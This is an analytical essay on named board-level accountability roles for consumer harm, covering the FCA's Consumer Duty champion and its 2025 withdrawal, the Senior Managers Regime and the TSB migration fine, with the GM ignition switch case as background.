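# Board-level accountability roles for consumer harm and safety

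## What a named board role is and how one can be designed

A company's board of directors is the small group that appoints its chief executive, approves its strategy and answers to its owners for how managers run it. Boards do most of their work as a group, but some also assign one subject to a particular person or subgroup, such as a bank director who speaks up for customers or an oil company's safety committee. A named role is a board-level position or committee that a company or its regulator has publicly or formally identified as answering for a stated kind of harm. Such roles exist in finance, hospitals, oil refining and aircraft manufacture, and more recently at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

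### How a board works

The standard text for companies listed in Britain is the *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), published by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). The FRC expects companies to apply the Code's broad principles, and either to follow its detailed provisions or to explain publicly why they have not. The Code still uses a 1992 definition of corporate governance, under which directors govern the company and shareholders appoint the directors and auditors.

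Executive directors, such as the chief executive and the finance director, run the business. Non-executive directors do not; their job is to oversee and challenge the people who do, and the FRC gives them a prime part in hiring and removing executives. An independent director is a non-executive without material ties to management or to a controlling shareholder. The FRC lists the ties that count against someone: a job at the company within the past five years, a material business relationship within the past three, share options, close family among the senior staff, a seat held on behalf of a large shareholder, more than nine years on the board. At least half the board, leaving out the chair, should be independent. (The board itself makes that judgement, and it may call a director independent who fails an item on the list, so long as it explains why.)

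Non-executives have other jobs, and most of what they know about the company comes from the managers they oversee. According to the FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024), the chief executive must make sure that management gives directors accurate and timely information. The FRC also advises non-executives to visit sites and talk to staff, presumably because they rely so much on managers for information.

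British boards are "unitary", meaning that executives and non-executives sit together and owe the same duties. A finance director's duties as a director extend to the whole business, including the factories and the complaints department. When the board gives work to a committee, it keeps responsibility for the material decisions. Shared responsibility is useful because a director who could say that product safety was somebody else's subject would have little reason to read the paper on it, and the board would lose the benefit of having a dozen people look at the same decision.

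### Why anyone would name one person

When responsibility is collective, it can be hard to establish after a failure who made the decisions. In 2014 General Motors released an internal inquiry into a faulty ignition switch. The company had taken more than a decade to recall 2.6 million cars, and AP reported that GM's own count linked the switch to at least 13 deaths. The inquiry covered more than 350 interviews and over 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. Anton Valukas, the former federal prosecutor who led it, wrote that "although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility." The switch had gone through committee after committee, and he called the identity of any actual decision-maker "impenetrable", in a passage that Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence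 Regarding Fatal Defect* reproduces.

Those were mostly groups of engineers and lawyers, well below GM's board. British banks provide better evidence of the same thing at the top of a company. After the financial crisis and a run of scandals, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that senior bankers had pleaded ignorance wherever they could. Where they could not, they said that everybody had been party to the decision, which the commission called the Murder on the Orient Express defence, after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects did it together. Regulators rarely overcame this defence, and they seldom took enforcement action against senior people, even after banks had failed.

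The commission went further and argued that some of the ignorance was deliberate, because executives knew that nobody would punish them for what they could not see. This claim deserves more caution than the enforcement record, since it concerns motives and politicians made it in the aftermath of a scandal. Still, a rule meant to keep every director attentive can clearly reward directors who avoid learning about problems.

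A separate gap is that customers and bystanders have no vote on who sits on the board, and the directors do not act for their benefit. Shareholders choose the directors. Under section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a British director must act in the way he or she considers, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, meaning its shareholders. In doing so, the director must "have regard" to other things, including relationships with customers and the effect of the company's operations on the community. The government's notes to the Act call this "enlightened shareholder value".

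Often this makes no difference, because injured customers sue, sales drop and the shareholders suffer too. It starts to matter when harm costs the company little because it is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace to its cause. Investors may not press the board to act in these cases. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that institutional shareholders had incentives to ignore warnings about mis-selling, and that the major banks had spent years ignoring warnings from consumer groups, regulators and members of Parliament about payment protection insurance, which the banks were mis-selling on a large scale. Nobody at the top of the banks had the job of acting on those warnings.

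### Four forms

The lightest remedy is a champion, a non-executive director whom the board asks to keep one subject on its agenda. The role carries no executive power or added legal liability. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes in *1. Plan*, its guidance for boards, that some boards find it useful to name a member as health and safety "champion". British financial firms have had a similar role for the treatment of retail customers, the Consumer Duty champion.

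An accountable executive is a senior manager responsible for an area assigned by the company. A regulator can personally sanction the executive for failing in that area. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted banks to assign every key responsibility to a specific senior individual, who would remain responsible even after delegating the work or when a group made the decision. The Senior Managers Regime in British finance grew out of that proposal.

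A board committee is a subgroup of directors to which the board delegates oversight of one subject. Nearly every large company has an audit committee, which oversees the accounts and the auditors. The FRC asks for at least three independent non-executives on it (two at smaller companies), one of them with recent financial experience, and says the chair of the board should not be a member. A safety committee uses the same design to oversee safety.

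The fourth form gives a body outside the board the power to appoint some or all of the directors. The AI developer Anthropic has such a body, its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The power to appoint directors does not necessarily include the power to instruct them. The FRC says that directors appointed from a company's workforce owe the same duties as the rest of the board and are not there solely to represent their colleagues. By the same reasoning, a director appointed by an outside trust would still have to act for the company.

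### Six questions about any such role

A board role's title is a poor guide to its powers. A "safety committee" may be able to halt a product at one company and only hear presentations at another. Six questions give a better picture of what a role can do.

1. Who holds the role? An executive has authority over staff and budgets but also has targets to hit. An independent director has neither. In guidance from 2001, the Health and Safety Commission's *Directors' responsibilities for health and safety*, the commission recommended that every board appoint a health and safety director, and it was content for the chairman or chief executive to take on the job.
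2. What harm does it cover? "Risk" in a company document usually means risk to the company. The FRC, for instance, asks boards to settle which principal risks they are willing to take in pursuit of their strategic objectives. An injury to a customer enters that calculation through what it costs the company, unless the role's remit names the injury itself.
3. What information reaches it? At GM, according to the passages from Valukas that GM Authority (2014), a trade news site, printed, nobody raised the switch with the highest levels of the company, and so the people best placed to demand answers did not know there was anything to ask. A named director at the top would have been just as much in the dark.
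4. What can it stop? The range runs from asking a question, through delaying a launch, to pulling a product from sale.
5. What happens to the holder after a failure? Possibly nothing. Shareholders may vote the director out, which the FRC's Code lets them do every year. For accountable executives in banks, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted fines and bans from the industry, and a criminal offence for recklessness.
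6. To whom does the holder answer? It may be the chief executive, the rest of the board, the shareholders, a regulator or an outside trust, and they want different things.

### One injury report, four routes

Suppose a company has two million pressure cookers in use, each with one user, and earned £20 from each. The lid has given way and burned 1 user in 10,000, or 200 people so far. No shop would notice the problem, since a retailer with 20,000 customers would see only two burns. An analyst in the company's complaints department pools the cases, works out the rate and writes a two-page report.

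A recall would cost the company more than compensating the people injured. If all 200 claim and the average payment is £25,000, the company pays £5 million. Recalling every cooker at £15 apiece would cost £30 million. The company also sells another 50,000 cookers a month, which earns it £1 million in profit and, at the same injury rate, leads to five more injuries costing £125,000. A director who considers only these sums could conclude in good faith that the company should carry on. Without a named role, the question may never reach the board. Engineers ask for more tests, lawyers estimate the claims, and sales continue without anybody having decided that they should.

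Suppose the board now has a champion, a retired surgeon who sits as a non-executive. The analyst's report is not addressed to her, so she sees it only if a manager mentions it or she asks for complaints data. She can then put it on the agenda and make the chief executive tell the other directors how many burns he expects by next year. If she is not satisfied, the FRC's Code provides for the board to record her unresolved concern in the minutes. She cannot stop the cookers from shipping, but she can get the board to make a decision instead of letting the matter drift, with a record of the date and who was present. This has some value, though less for the five people who will be burned next month.

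With an accountable executive the report has an addressee. The operations director answers for product safety, and if her authority extends that far she can halt sales the same afternoon. Should a regulator come asking later, the test would be whether she took reasonable steps: what a person in that post could reasonably have done to prevent the breach, whatever the outcome. Ignoring the report is therefore dangerous for her. But halting sales costs £1 million a month, and her boss will notice. Commissioning a second laboratory test might protect her nearly as well as a halt would, depending on how exacting the regulator is, and the cookers would go on selling while the laboratory worked. (All this supposes a regulator with power over individuals. If kitchenware has none, the worst she faces is the sack.)

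A board committee of three independent directors meets every quarter. If the report arrives the week after the March meeting, they read it in June, by which time the company has sold another 150,000 cookers and can expect another 15 injuries from them. Unlike the champion, they have time set aside for the subject, can call managers in, and can pay for outside advice if the board funds them as the FRC recommends for audit committees. That makes assurance possible, meaning that the people who check whether a control works are not the people who run it. If they recommend a recall and the full board refuses, the FRC's guidance gives the committee the right to report the disagreement in the annual report to shareholders, whom the refusal has saved £25 million.

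The outside body, such as a trust that appoints two of the seven directors, probably never sees the analyst's report unless its founding documents entitle it to information. Its influence came earlier, when it chose its directors. Those two read the same papers as the other five, argue for a recall and lose the vote. If the trust had appointed four of the seven, the board could have approved the recall over the shareholders' objections, because most of the directors would not have owed their seats to anyone who profits from the cookers. Those four would still owe a duty to the company and might vote to keep selling. The trust could then replace them, but that would depend on its members paying attention and on someone holding them to account for doing so.

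### Two standing objections

Critics of named roles tend to say that naming one person lets the other directors avoid responsibility. The Health and Safety Commission evidently saw this danger, because the leaflet in which it recommended a health and safety director also warned that the appointment should not detract from the responsibilities of the other directors or of the board as a whole. The law firm Linklaters makes a similar point about finance in *The Consumer Duty and the Champion*, where the champion leaves the board's collective responsibility unchanged. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act, too, any director can be prosecuted if their consent, connivance or neglect lay behind a company's offence.

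That is what the law expects, but the champion's colleagues may relax anyway. Board minutes from before and after an appointment, if available, would help to show whether directors without the title still ask about safety or whether only the champion raises it. It would also help to know whether regulators ever pursue directors who did not have the title.

Critics object that naming someone produces a scapegoat. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards lent this objection some support, even though it recommended individual accountability, because it thought that punishing a few individuals had fed a myth of "rotten apples" and drawn attention away from deeper failings. CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013), a law firm's commentary, argued that the Commission's plan was unfair because it would criminalise individuals for decisions that boards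 usually take together and would make them prove their own innocence. Fear of that treatment might also deter good candidates, a worry that Euromoney's *Commission on banking standards makes it harder to recruit new RBS chief* raised about the top job at RBS, a rescued bank.

Whether someone was a scapegoat depends on facts that can be checked, at least in principle: whether they had seen the warning, whether they could have acted on it, and how senior they were compared with whoever set the targets and the budget. Even seniority can be hard to establish. GM forced out 15 people over the ignition switch, and accounts of their rank differ. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Brutally tough' GM report sheds new light faulty ignition switch* reports that none of the people GM punished were top executives, whereas MPR News' *GM review found 'history of failures' in ignition debacle* (2014) quotes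 Mary Barra, the chief executive, as saying that well over half of those dismissed were "executives or higher". Both can be true if "executive" is a fairly common rank at a company of that size.

Both objections apply if the named person loses their job while colleagues who read the same report keep theirs. In that case, the role has made one person a scapegoat and excused the others.

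## The Consumer Duty board champion in British finance

In 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, asked those firms to have a Consumer Duty champion on their boards. It dropped the request in February 2025. There is a fair amount of documentation on the role, but it provides much better evidence of whether firms appointed champions than of whether customers benefited.

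The champion's role concerned the Consumer Duty, a set of rules requiring firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, mainly members of the public and very small businesses. The FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022) groups these outcomes under four headings: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support. Firms must meet the standard reasonably expected of a prudent firm selling the same product to the same sort of customer. The Duty took effect on 31 July 2023 for products still on sale and a year later for closed ones, such as a savings account that a bank no longer offers. At least once a year, the board must review and approve a report on the outcomes customers received and agree what to do about the bad ones. According to the FCA's *Consumer Duty* web page, the first reports were due by 31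 July 2024.

This gave the champion a stronger basis for objecting than company law gives an ordinary director. A champion who thought a loan was poor value could cite a rule about value, without first arguing that the loan would eventually cost the bank money.

### A named person without the consequences

The FCA's original proposal relied on the annual board report and did not include a champion. The FCA's *A new Consumer Duty* records that most consumer organisations replied to the consultation that the report could become a tick-box exercise. Their suggestions included making a named individual on the board responsible for the Duty, "with clear consequences for a breach". The FCA added the board role but did not attach consequences to it. Senior managers would be accountable for customer outcomes in their own areas, and the board would be accountable for outcomes across the firm.

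FG22/5 describes the role in one paragraph. The FCA expected firms to have a board-level champion who, with the chair and chief executive, would make sure that directors discussed the Duty regularly and raised it wherever it was relevant. The champion should be an independent non-executive director "where possible". Smaller firms could be less formal about the role.

The FCA's expectations for the champion were guidance. The FCA uses "must" for what its rules require and "should" for what a firm ought to consider but need not follow in detail, and it said that firms "should" have a champion. By contrast, its rules have required larger banks and insurers since 2016 to appoint a whistleblowers' champion, normally a non-executive, to oversee how the firm handles its staff's reports of wrongdoing. A firm with no Consumer Duty champion could still argue that it met the Duty some other way.

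Like other champions, the Consumer Duty champion took on no added personal liability. In *What does it take to be a Consumer Duty champion?*, a note for the law firm Slaughter and May, Broadbent (2023) reported that the FCA had not made the role one of the "prescribed responsibilities" that firms assign to named people under the Senior Managers Regime. Another law firm, Linklaters, assured appointees that they were not "on the hook" for every breach.

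Broadbent describes a job with two halves. The champion was to support the chair and chief executive in raising the Duty, and also to challenge the board and management on how well they were putting it into practice. These can pull apart. A director who has spent a year helping the chief executive to promote the Duty is not in the best position to tell him that the firm is doing badly at it. (In a small firm the chair could be the champion, and would then be supporting himself.)

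The FCA supplied a list of questions for the champion and chair to use in challenging the board. The questions covered what data the firm has about its customers and where the gaps are, whether some groups are getting worse outcomes than others and why, and who is accountable for the improvements and when they will happen. These are good questions, but the champion, like any non-executive, had to rely on management for the answers.

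Broadbent also suggested that champions could make the Duty a standing agenda item and ask directors and senior managers for regular written confirmation that they were focusing on customer outcomes. Asking for written confirmation would have made box-ticking very easy, because the signed statements might protect a champion from criticism without containing any information about customers.

### What the regulator found

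The FCA first looked at champions in January 2023, when it reviewed firms' plans for introducing the Duty. By Broadbent's account, most of the firms reviewed had appointed someone at a suitable level, and one large group had won praise for appointing two. The FCA criticised one firm for proposing a champion who seemed too junior to challenge its approach. It also disliked a small number of firms' plans to share the role across the whole board or executive, because sharing would probably dilute it. The Duty was still six months away, so the FCA could not yet assess how champions carried out the role.

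The first annual reports provided a better test. The FCA's *Consumer Duty Board Reports* (2024), published that December, is based on reports from 180 firms in banking, insurance, payments, investments and consumer credit, including 55 smaller firms, some with fewer than ten employees. The regulator also asked for the supporting papers that directors had seen and any minutes. Reviewers rated each report on areas such as governance, price and value, the treatment of vulnerable customers, and the plan of action.

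The FCA wrote that good reports "evidenced the positive influence of the Consumer Duty Board Champion". Some of these reports included a statement from the champion, a description of the champion's responsibilities, or an account of how the champion had reviewed changes made during the year.

That is thin evidence that champions had influence. Firms wrote these reports themselves, knowing that the regulator could ask to see them, and a statement from the champion does little to show that the champion affected any decision. Involvement in reviewing changes is more promising evidence, but the FCA gave no example of a change that came out differently because a champion had objected.

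The FCA gave an example of a director making a difference. A board member at one firm did not believe that current plans would solve a problem affecting vulnerable customers, and pressed for a clear plan, which a senior manager was then responsible for producing. Champions are meant to do this, but the FCA did not say whether the director was the champion, so an ordinary board member may have done it without the title.

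Compliance teams had written some of the weak reports almost alone, with little input from the people who ran the products. Other firms did not define a good outcome, or did not explain why they had chosen the thresholds for their data. One firm described its work for vulnerable customers in detail, but its own figures indicated that fewer than half of those customers were getting good outcomes. Some planned actions had no owner and no deadline.

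A competent champion should have caught the mismatch between the figures and the description, since spotting it required no technical knowledge. The FCA did not mention the champion among the faults it listed, or report whether the firms with weak reports had one. Some of them probably did, since many firms had appointed a champion by early 2023. The FCA had 180 reports and many sets of minutes, so it was well placed to compare boards where the champion spoke up with boards where the champion was silent or missing, but it published no such comparison.

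### The withdrawal

On 24 December 2024, thirteen days after the review came out, the Prime Minister, the Chancellor and the Business Secretary wrote to regulators asking for ideas to promote growth. They wanted each regulator to propose five measurable commitments or changes it could make within a year. The FCA's board held an extraordinary meeting on 14 January to discuss a draft reply (FCA, 2025). The minutes record that directors asked for assurance that the organisation could deliver what it was offering, but do not mention the champion.

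Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, signed the reply two days later. In *A new approach to ensure regulators and regulations support growth* (2025), he set out the work already planned to reduce the burden of regulation, and then ways to "go further". The first of these was removing the champion, "now the Duty is in effect". He also asked ministers to accept that the FCA, in choosing which risks to pursue, would not stop all harm.

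The change took effect on 27 February. Rathi (2025) announced in *The Gordian knot of growth*, a speech to insurance chief executives, that boards could decide for themselves from that morning. On its website, the FCA gave the dates the Duty had come into force and concluded that it "should therefore be well-embedded" in firms' discussions, processes and policies.

The FCA inferred from the passage of time that the Duty had settled in, and cited no finding that it had. Eleven weeks earlier, it had published a list of firms' failings, which noted that several firms claimed their culture or strategy fitted the Duty without offering any evidence. For closed products, the Duty had been in force for only seven months. In 2022, the FCA had promised to assess how well firms were embedding the Duty in a post-implementation review, and to consider adding requirements depending on what it found. It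 did not mention such a review when it explained why it was dropping the champion role.

Rathi later told MPs that the FCA had always regarded the role as most important during implementation, in 2023 and 2024. The FCA's December review gives this some support, calling the champion a key stakeholder "particularly for this first report". But the paragraph of FG22/5 that created the role gives no end date.

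### The argument over its removal

Dame Siobhain McDonagh, a Labour MP, challenged Rathi at the House of Commons Treasury Committee on 25 March 2025. According to the UK Parliament transcript, she suggested that the FCA was "virtue signalling" about growth. She said the champion cost nothing and focused boards' attention. She added that her late sister, who had held the role at Standard Life, read every document that went out to consumers because she saw that as her responsibility.

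McDonagh was right that scrapping the role saves almost nothing, but her example shows that this is true only when the champion does little with it. Reading everything a large pensions company sends its customers takes a lot of a director's time. It also gives the board a director who knows what customers were told, knowledge the board would struggle to get from a management summary.

Rathi answered that boards remained responsible for the Duty and that the 42,000 firms the FCA regulated needed flexibility, since some had boards of only two people. This was a weak reason for changing the guidance, because FG22/5 had never demanded the same formality from small firms. He also said that some chairs wanted the entire board to take the Duty seriously and had other ways of arranging this. Two years earlier, the FCA had criticised firms for spreading the champion's role across the entire board.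 The two positions are compatible if a new subject needs one person responsible for it and an established one does not, but the case for the change then depends largely on whether the Duty is established.

McDonagh replied that "if everybody is responsible, nobody is responsible." The committee's chair agreed, and said the boards she had seen fail had often done so because someone thought someone else was dealing with the problem. Rathi acknowledged that this was a strong point, but said the FCA could not argue that the role was "absolutely essential" to the Duty, though very few governance arrangements would meet that standard.

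Lawyers were mostly unmoved for a different reason, which was that they thought the removal changed little. Omar Salem of the law firm Fox Williams called it "largely performative" in Vixio's *FCA's Ditching Of Consumer Duty Champion Requirement 'Performative'* (2025). He said that everyone already knew the Duty was a priority for the FCA and that the role had fairly limited impact. Linklaters went further and doubted that the FCA had conceded anything. The champion never appeared in the rules themselves, so even before February 2025 it would have been hard to fault a firm that could show proper board challenge without one. Simmons & Simmons' *Consumer Duty* (2025), by contrast, described the governance requirements as now "much less prescriptive".

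Linklaters has the stronger legal argument. But McDonagh's claim was about how directors behave, and a role that creates no legal obligation might still change what they say in meetings. Salem's remark about limited impact does concern behaviour, and he may well be right, but it was a practitioner's impression.

Baxter reports in *FCA's plan to axe Consumer Duty board champions 'questionable'* that Mike Barrett, consulting director at the consultancy the Lang Cat, worried that the FCA might be removing the role too soon. Max Savoie of the law firm Sidley Austin told Vixio that some firms might read the change as a loss of interest in governance, although he did not think the FCA meant it that way. He also saw an advantage for firms that struggled to find a suitable champion, since they could now split the work between several people.

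### What nineteen months can show

The Duty had been in force for just under 19 months when the FCA withdrew its expectation that boards have a champion. By then, firms had completed one round of annual reports, and the second was not due until that summer, so nobody could check whether a board with an active champion had fixed in its second year the problems it had found in its first.

Firms did make changes in that time. In the reports that the FCA reviewed, a large retail bank had examined more than 650 of its communications to customers and found that 99% needed changes. Another bank had raised interest rates on some savings accounts, and a wealth manager had dropped minimum fees on certain products. These changes can't be credited to the champions, because the role arrived together with the new rules, the annual report and a new conduct rule for staff, any of which could have produced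 the same changes. The FCA could have tested what the champion added by asking half of the larger firms to appoint one and comparing complaints two years later, but it asked them all at once.

The FCA did have data on outcomes. Rathi told the Treasury Committee that complaints about insurance and claims handling to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms, had risen 18% in the latest period. He cited this to show that the FCA follows the data wherever it sees a problem. To judge the champion role, someone would have to break such figures down by firm and compare them with what each champion had done. Without that comparison, the 19 months are poor evidence of whether the role was worth keeping.

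The withdrawal could in principle have allowed the missing comparison between firms with and without champions, but it is hard to say how many firms have kept theirs. The FCA left the decision to each board, and Slaughter and May noted in an update to Broadbent's note that existing champions could carry on and firms could still appoint new ones. The BVRLA, the trade association for vehicle rental and leasing, said in its *Consumer Duty Board Champion role update* that it would amend its inspections of leasing brokers now that the FCA no longer expected a champion, which would leave brokers with one less outside check on whether they had kept the role.

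When the FCA updated its review of board reports in August 2025, six months after the withdrawal, it kept the passage on the champion's positive influence. For smaller firms, which may have no compliance department and sometimes no board, the regulator suggests a "critical friend", someone who understands the Duty well enough to give impartial feedback on the firm's approach and its report. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA updates Consumer Duty board reports webpage by providing further insights* (2026) reported that the FCA repeated this suggestion in an update of 24 February 2026. The FCA therefore still encourages the smallest firms to find a particular person to challenge them, although a large bank can leave that job to its board as a whole.

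Comparing firms that kept a champion with firms that did not creates a selection problem. A board that keeps the role voluntarily probably cared more about its customers in the first place, so fewer complaints at such a firm might have little to do with the champion. Comparing minutes from the same board before and after it dropped the role would be more useful.

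## Personal responsibility under the Senior Managers Regime

Senior executives of a British bank, unlike its Consumer Duty champion, are personally liable under the Senior Managers Regime. Since March 2016, regulators have been able to fine or ban them for failing to take reasonable steps to control the parts of the business assigned to them. The regime makes them accountable executives in the sense used here.

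Parliament created the regime after the 2008 crisis to stop senior bankers from escaping individual blame by claiming that everyone was responsible. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains this purpose by quoting the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which argued that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and insurers, runs the regime jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. The regime covered insurers in full from December 2018 and roughly 48,000 other financial firms from December 2019.

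### From appointment to sanction

A bank first works out which of its people hold a "senior management function". These include the chief executive and the heads of finance, risk and operations. They also include the non-executives who chair the board and its audit, risk and remuneration committees. A catch-all function covers any executive who has overall responsibility for an area and holds no other function. Executives can hold these functions without sitting on the board.

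The bank must satisfy itself that each candidate is fit and proper, meaning honest, competent and financially sound, and must ask former employers for references going back six years. It then applies to the regulators, and the candidate normally cannot start until they approve. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, and firms withdrew 98. About 5% of candidates had an interview. The PRA had never formally rejected anyone, although some withdrawals probably amounted to refusals.

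Each function has its own duties. The regulators also keep a list of prescribed responsibilities, and the firm must assign each one to a senior manager. The list includes responsibility for the firm's culture, its whistleblowing arrangements and its compliance with the rules on outsourcing.

Two documents record who is responsible for what. A statement of responsibilities sets out one manager's duties, and a responsibilities map shows how the whole firm is managed and governed. After a failure, an investigator can use them to see who was responsible for the matter, which Anton Valukas could not establish about the ignition switch at General Motors.

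Senior managers are subject to the duty of responsibility in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. A regulator can act against a senior manager if the firm broke a regulatory requirement, the manager was responsible for the activity, and the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 separately requires managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation.

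When judging what was reasonable, the PRA considers the firm's size and complexity, how long the manager had been in the post, and whether they properly arranged and monitored any delegation. An operations chief who is six weeks into the job and struggling with a system someone else bought has a much better defence than the person who bought it.

Banks also have to defer part of their senior people's bonuses so that they can withhold it later. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 incidents that led them to cut somebody's variable pay. But the pay rules are older than the regime, and the PRA could not show that the regime had added to the cuts.

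### Who has to prove it

The Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 originally put the burden of proof on the manager. If a regulator showed that a bank had broken a rule in the manager's area, the manager would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could prove they had taken reasonable steps. In October 2015, five months before the regime began, the Treasury announced that it would drop this provision, and a further Act in 2016 required regulators to prove that the manager had not taken reasonable steps.

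The Treasury was about to extend the regime to thousands of small firms and thought a reversed burden of proof would be disproportionate for them. Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, said dropping it would make little difference to the substance of the regime.

He was probably right about well-documented cases. The burden of proof matters more when records are thin. If nobody wrote down why a manager accepted a supplier's assurances, the manager loses under the 2013 version but may well escape liability under the 2016 one. Reversing the burden would have given managers a strong reason to record their decisions, although many of those records would have served only to protect the people who wrote them.

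### TSB's computer migration

In April 2018, TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved onto a new computer platform that failed almost immediately. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, details what the regulator thought reasonable steps required.

TSB separated from Lloyds in 2014 but continued to rent Lloyds' systems. Sabadell, a Spanish bank, bought TSB in 2015, partly because it expected to save money by moving TSB onto a version of its own platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known as SABIS, would build and run the new platform. Abarca had been chief executive of the Spanish SABIS company before he joined TSB in October 2015, so he had to supervise his former firm. The PRA found that TSB as a whole had relied too heavily on SABIS because the two belonged to the same group, but it did not criticise Abarca's appointment.

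He had very little room to argue that the migration was someone else's job. His statement of responsibilities made him responsible for designing and managing it. He was also accountable for TSB's compliance with the outsourcing rules in its dealings with SABIS, and the bank's risk register listed him as owner of the risk that the migration would cause "operational instability".

The move was due in November 2017. Testing ran late, and Abarca played a key part in the decision to postpone it. The replacement plan soon fell behind schedule too. In January 2018, TSB's risk team warned that keeping to an April date would mean departing from three of the principles the bank had adopted in the autumn to limit the move's risks.

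TSB had other warnings. SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors with which TSB had no direct contracts, and in October 2017 the chief risk officer reported to the board that TSB still could not understand its exposure to them. TSB had moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and all of them had problems. According to an executive report that Abarca helped produce, testing had missed some of the faults and recovery had been too slow.

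On 5 April 2018, SABIS wrote to Abarca to confirm that the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would turn up nothing worrying. Three of the four subcontractors it considered critical had sent confirmations, which SABIS had requested only the day before. The fourth replied on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give Lloyds notice and so lose its fallback. All but one of the confirmations included caveats about unfinished work.

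Abarca then signed an attestation for the board. One paragraph repeated SABIS's statement that it expected to be ready and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The directors received a 972-page memo, but their papers did not include the letter from SABIS. They relied on Abarca's assurance, which was based on what SABIS had told him, and SABIS was relying on its subcontractors.

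TSB's data moved across successfully over the weekend of 20 to 22 April, but the platform did not work properly. Customers had trouble with online, mobile and telephone banking. The problems affected all 550 branches and, according to the PRA, 1.9 million customers. TSB did not return to normal until December.

The PRA found that Abarca had failed to do three things:

- make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS's ability to do the job, particularly after the trouble with the early services;
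- obtain enough assurance that SABIS and its critical subcontractors had finished their preparations, and that SABIS had its subcontractors under control;
- consider properly whether he needed to investigate further before vouching for SABIS to the board.

In each case, he failed to check. The PRA noted that he had not asked SABIS for an updated confirmation before the board's decision on 18 April. A manager in his place could have done that in an afternoon, and a frank reply might have delayed the move. The PRA did not expect him to guarantee that the platform would work, and it did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

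His fine was 15% of his £777,357 income for the year, or £116,600. A 30% discount for settling reduced it to £81,620, about 38 days' pay before tax. TSB's fines came to £48.65 million, almost 600 times as much. Mishcon de Reya's *Following a joint investigation, the PRA and FCA have fined TSB Bank* (2023) gives the split as £29.75 million to the FCA and £18.9 million to the PRA. TSB also paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to the PRA. Finextra's *TSB fined £48.6 million over operational resilience failures* reports that the affair cost the bank £366 million and that its chief executive lost his job over it.

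On the facts that can be checked, Abarca looks like a fair target rather than a scapegoat, because he had seen the warnings, had the authority to demand evidence, and sat on the bank's executive committee. But Sabadell had set the original timetable and wanted the savings, and the board went ahead even though its own risk officer had told it about the subcontractors. No other TSB manager appears to have been fined. The regime worked as designed in that a regulator could identify the responsible person and say what he should have done, but this took five years, and the penalty was smaller than many bankers' annual bonuses.

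### How often regulators use the power

Cases like Abarca's are rare. Money Age's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* published figures obtained by the consultancy Bovill. In the regime's first four and a half years, the FCA opened 34 investigations, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. A later information request, reported in City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*, showed 68 investigations into senior managers since 2017. The FCA had closed 35 of them and issued two final notices, so at least 33 closed without a final notice.

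Open cases against senior managers have also fallen, from 47 in April 2022 (Macfarlanes, *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*) to 23 by November 2024, according to the FCA. The law firm Ashurst then found a modest revival, with seven new cases against senior managers between November 2024 and July 2025, three of them against chief executives. The FCA had opened only one in the earlier part of 2024.

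More recent totals do not count senior managers separately. Financial Institutions News' *FCA publishes inaugural Enforcement Watch* (2026) reports that the FCA opened 23 enforcement operations between June and December 2025, six of them into individuals only. According to AML Intelligence, the FCA had 127 operations open at the end of March 2026, involving 218 individuals. Many of those people may never have held a senior post in a regulated firm. Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* reports that the FCA's final notices of all kinds fell from 37 to 30 over the year.

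Some of the successful cases had little to do with customers. Howard Kennedy's *FCA Enforcement Watch* lists Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, among the recent high-profile cases. The FCA banned him over a misleading letter that Barclays had sent it about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. His ban is weak evidence that the regime makes managers control harm.

The PRA responds that the regime is mainly a tool for supervision. When the PRA tells a bank to fix something, it asks which senior manager will do it, and it increasingly puts that request in writing. In an internal survey, about 70% of its supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. This is plausible, and a count of fines would not capture such requests. But such requests work better if managers believe they could be fined, and anyone who reads the figures above may conclude that a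 fine is unlikely.

### What firms told their regulators

The PRA's 2020 evaluation is the fullest official assessment of whether the regime works. It drew on regulatory data, outside publications, a survey of 140 banks and insurers (120 replied), and interviews with practitioners, advisers and supervisors. Around 95% of the firms that replied said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry.

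This number is hard to rely on because the firms were answering their own regulator, which decides whom they may appoint and can fine them. Few would have seen any advantage in telling it that its flagship reform had failed, and the PRA advised "a degree of caution" for this reason. The PRA was also asking people whether their own work had been worthwhile, since one half of the survey went to the senior manager responsible for implementing the regime and the other to the department that ran it.

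The question was also likely to draw favourable answers because it asked about behaviour among regulated firms in general. While 94% of senior managers reported an improvement in response to that question, 83% did so when asked about their own working practices and those of immediate colleagues. Neither question covered harm to customers, and the evaluation measured the regime against its original aims of making individuals take more responsibility and making it easier to hold them to account.

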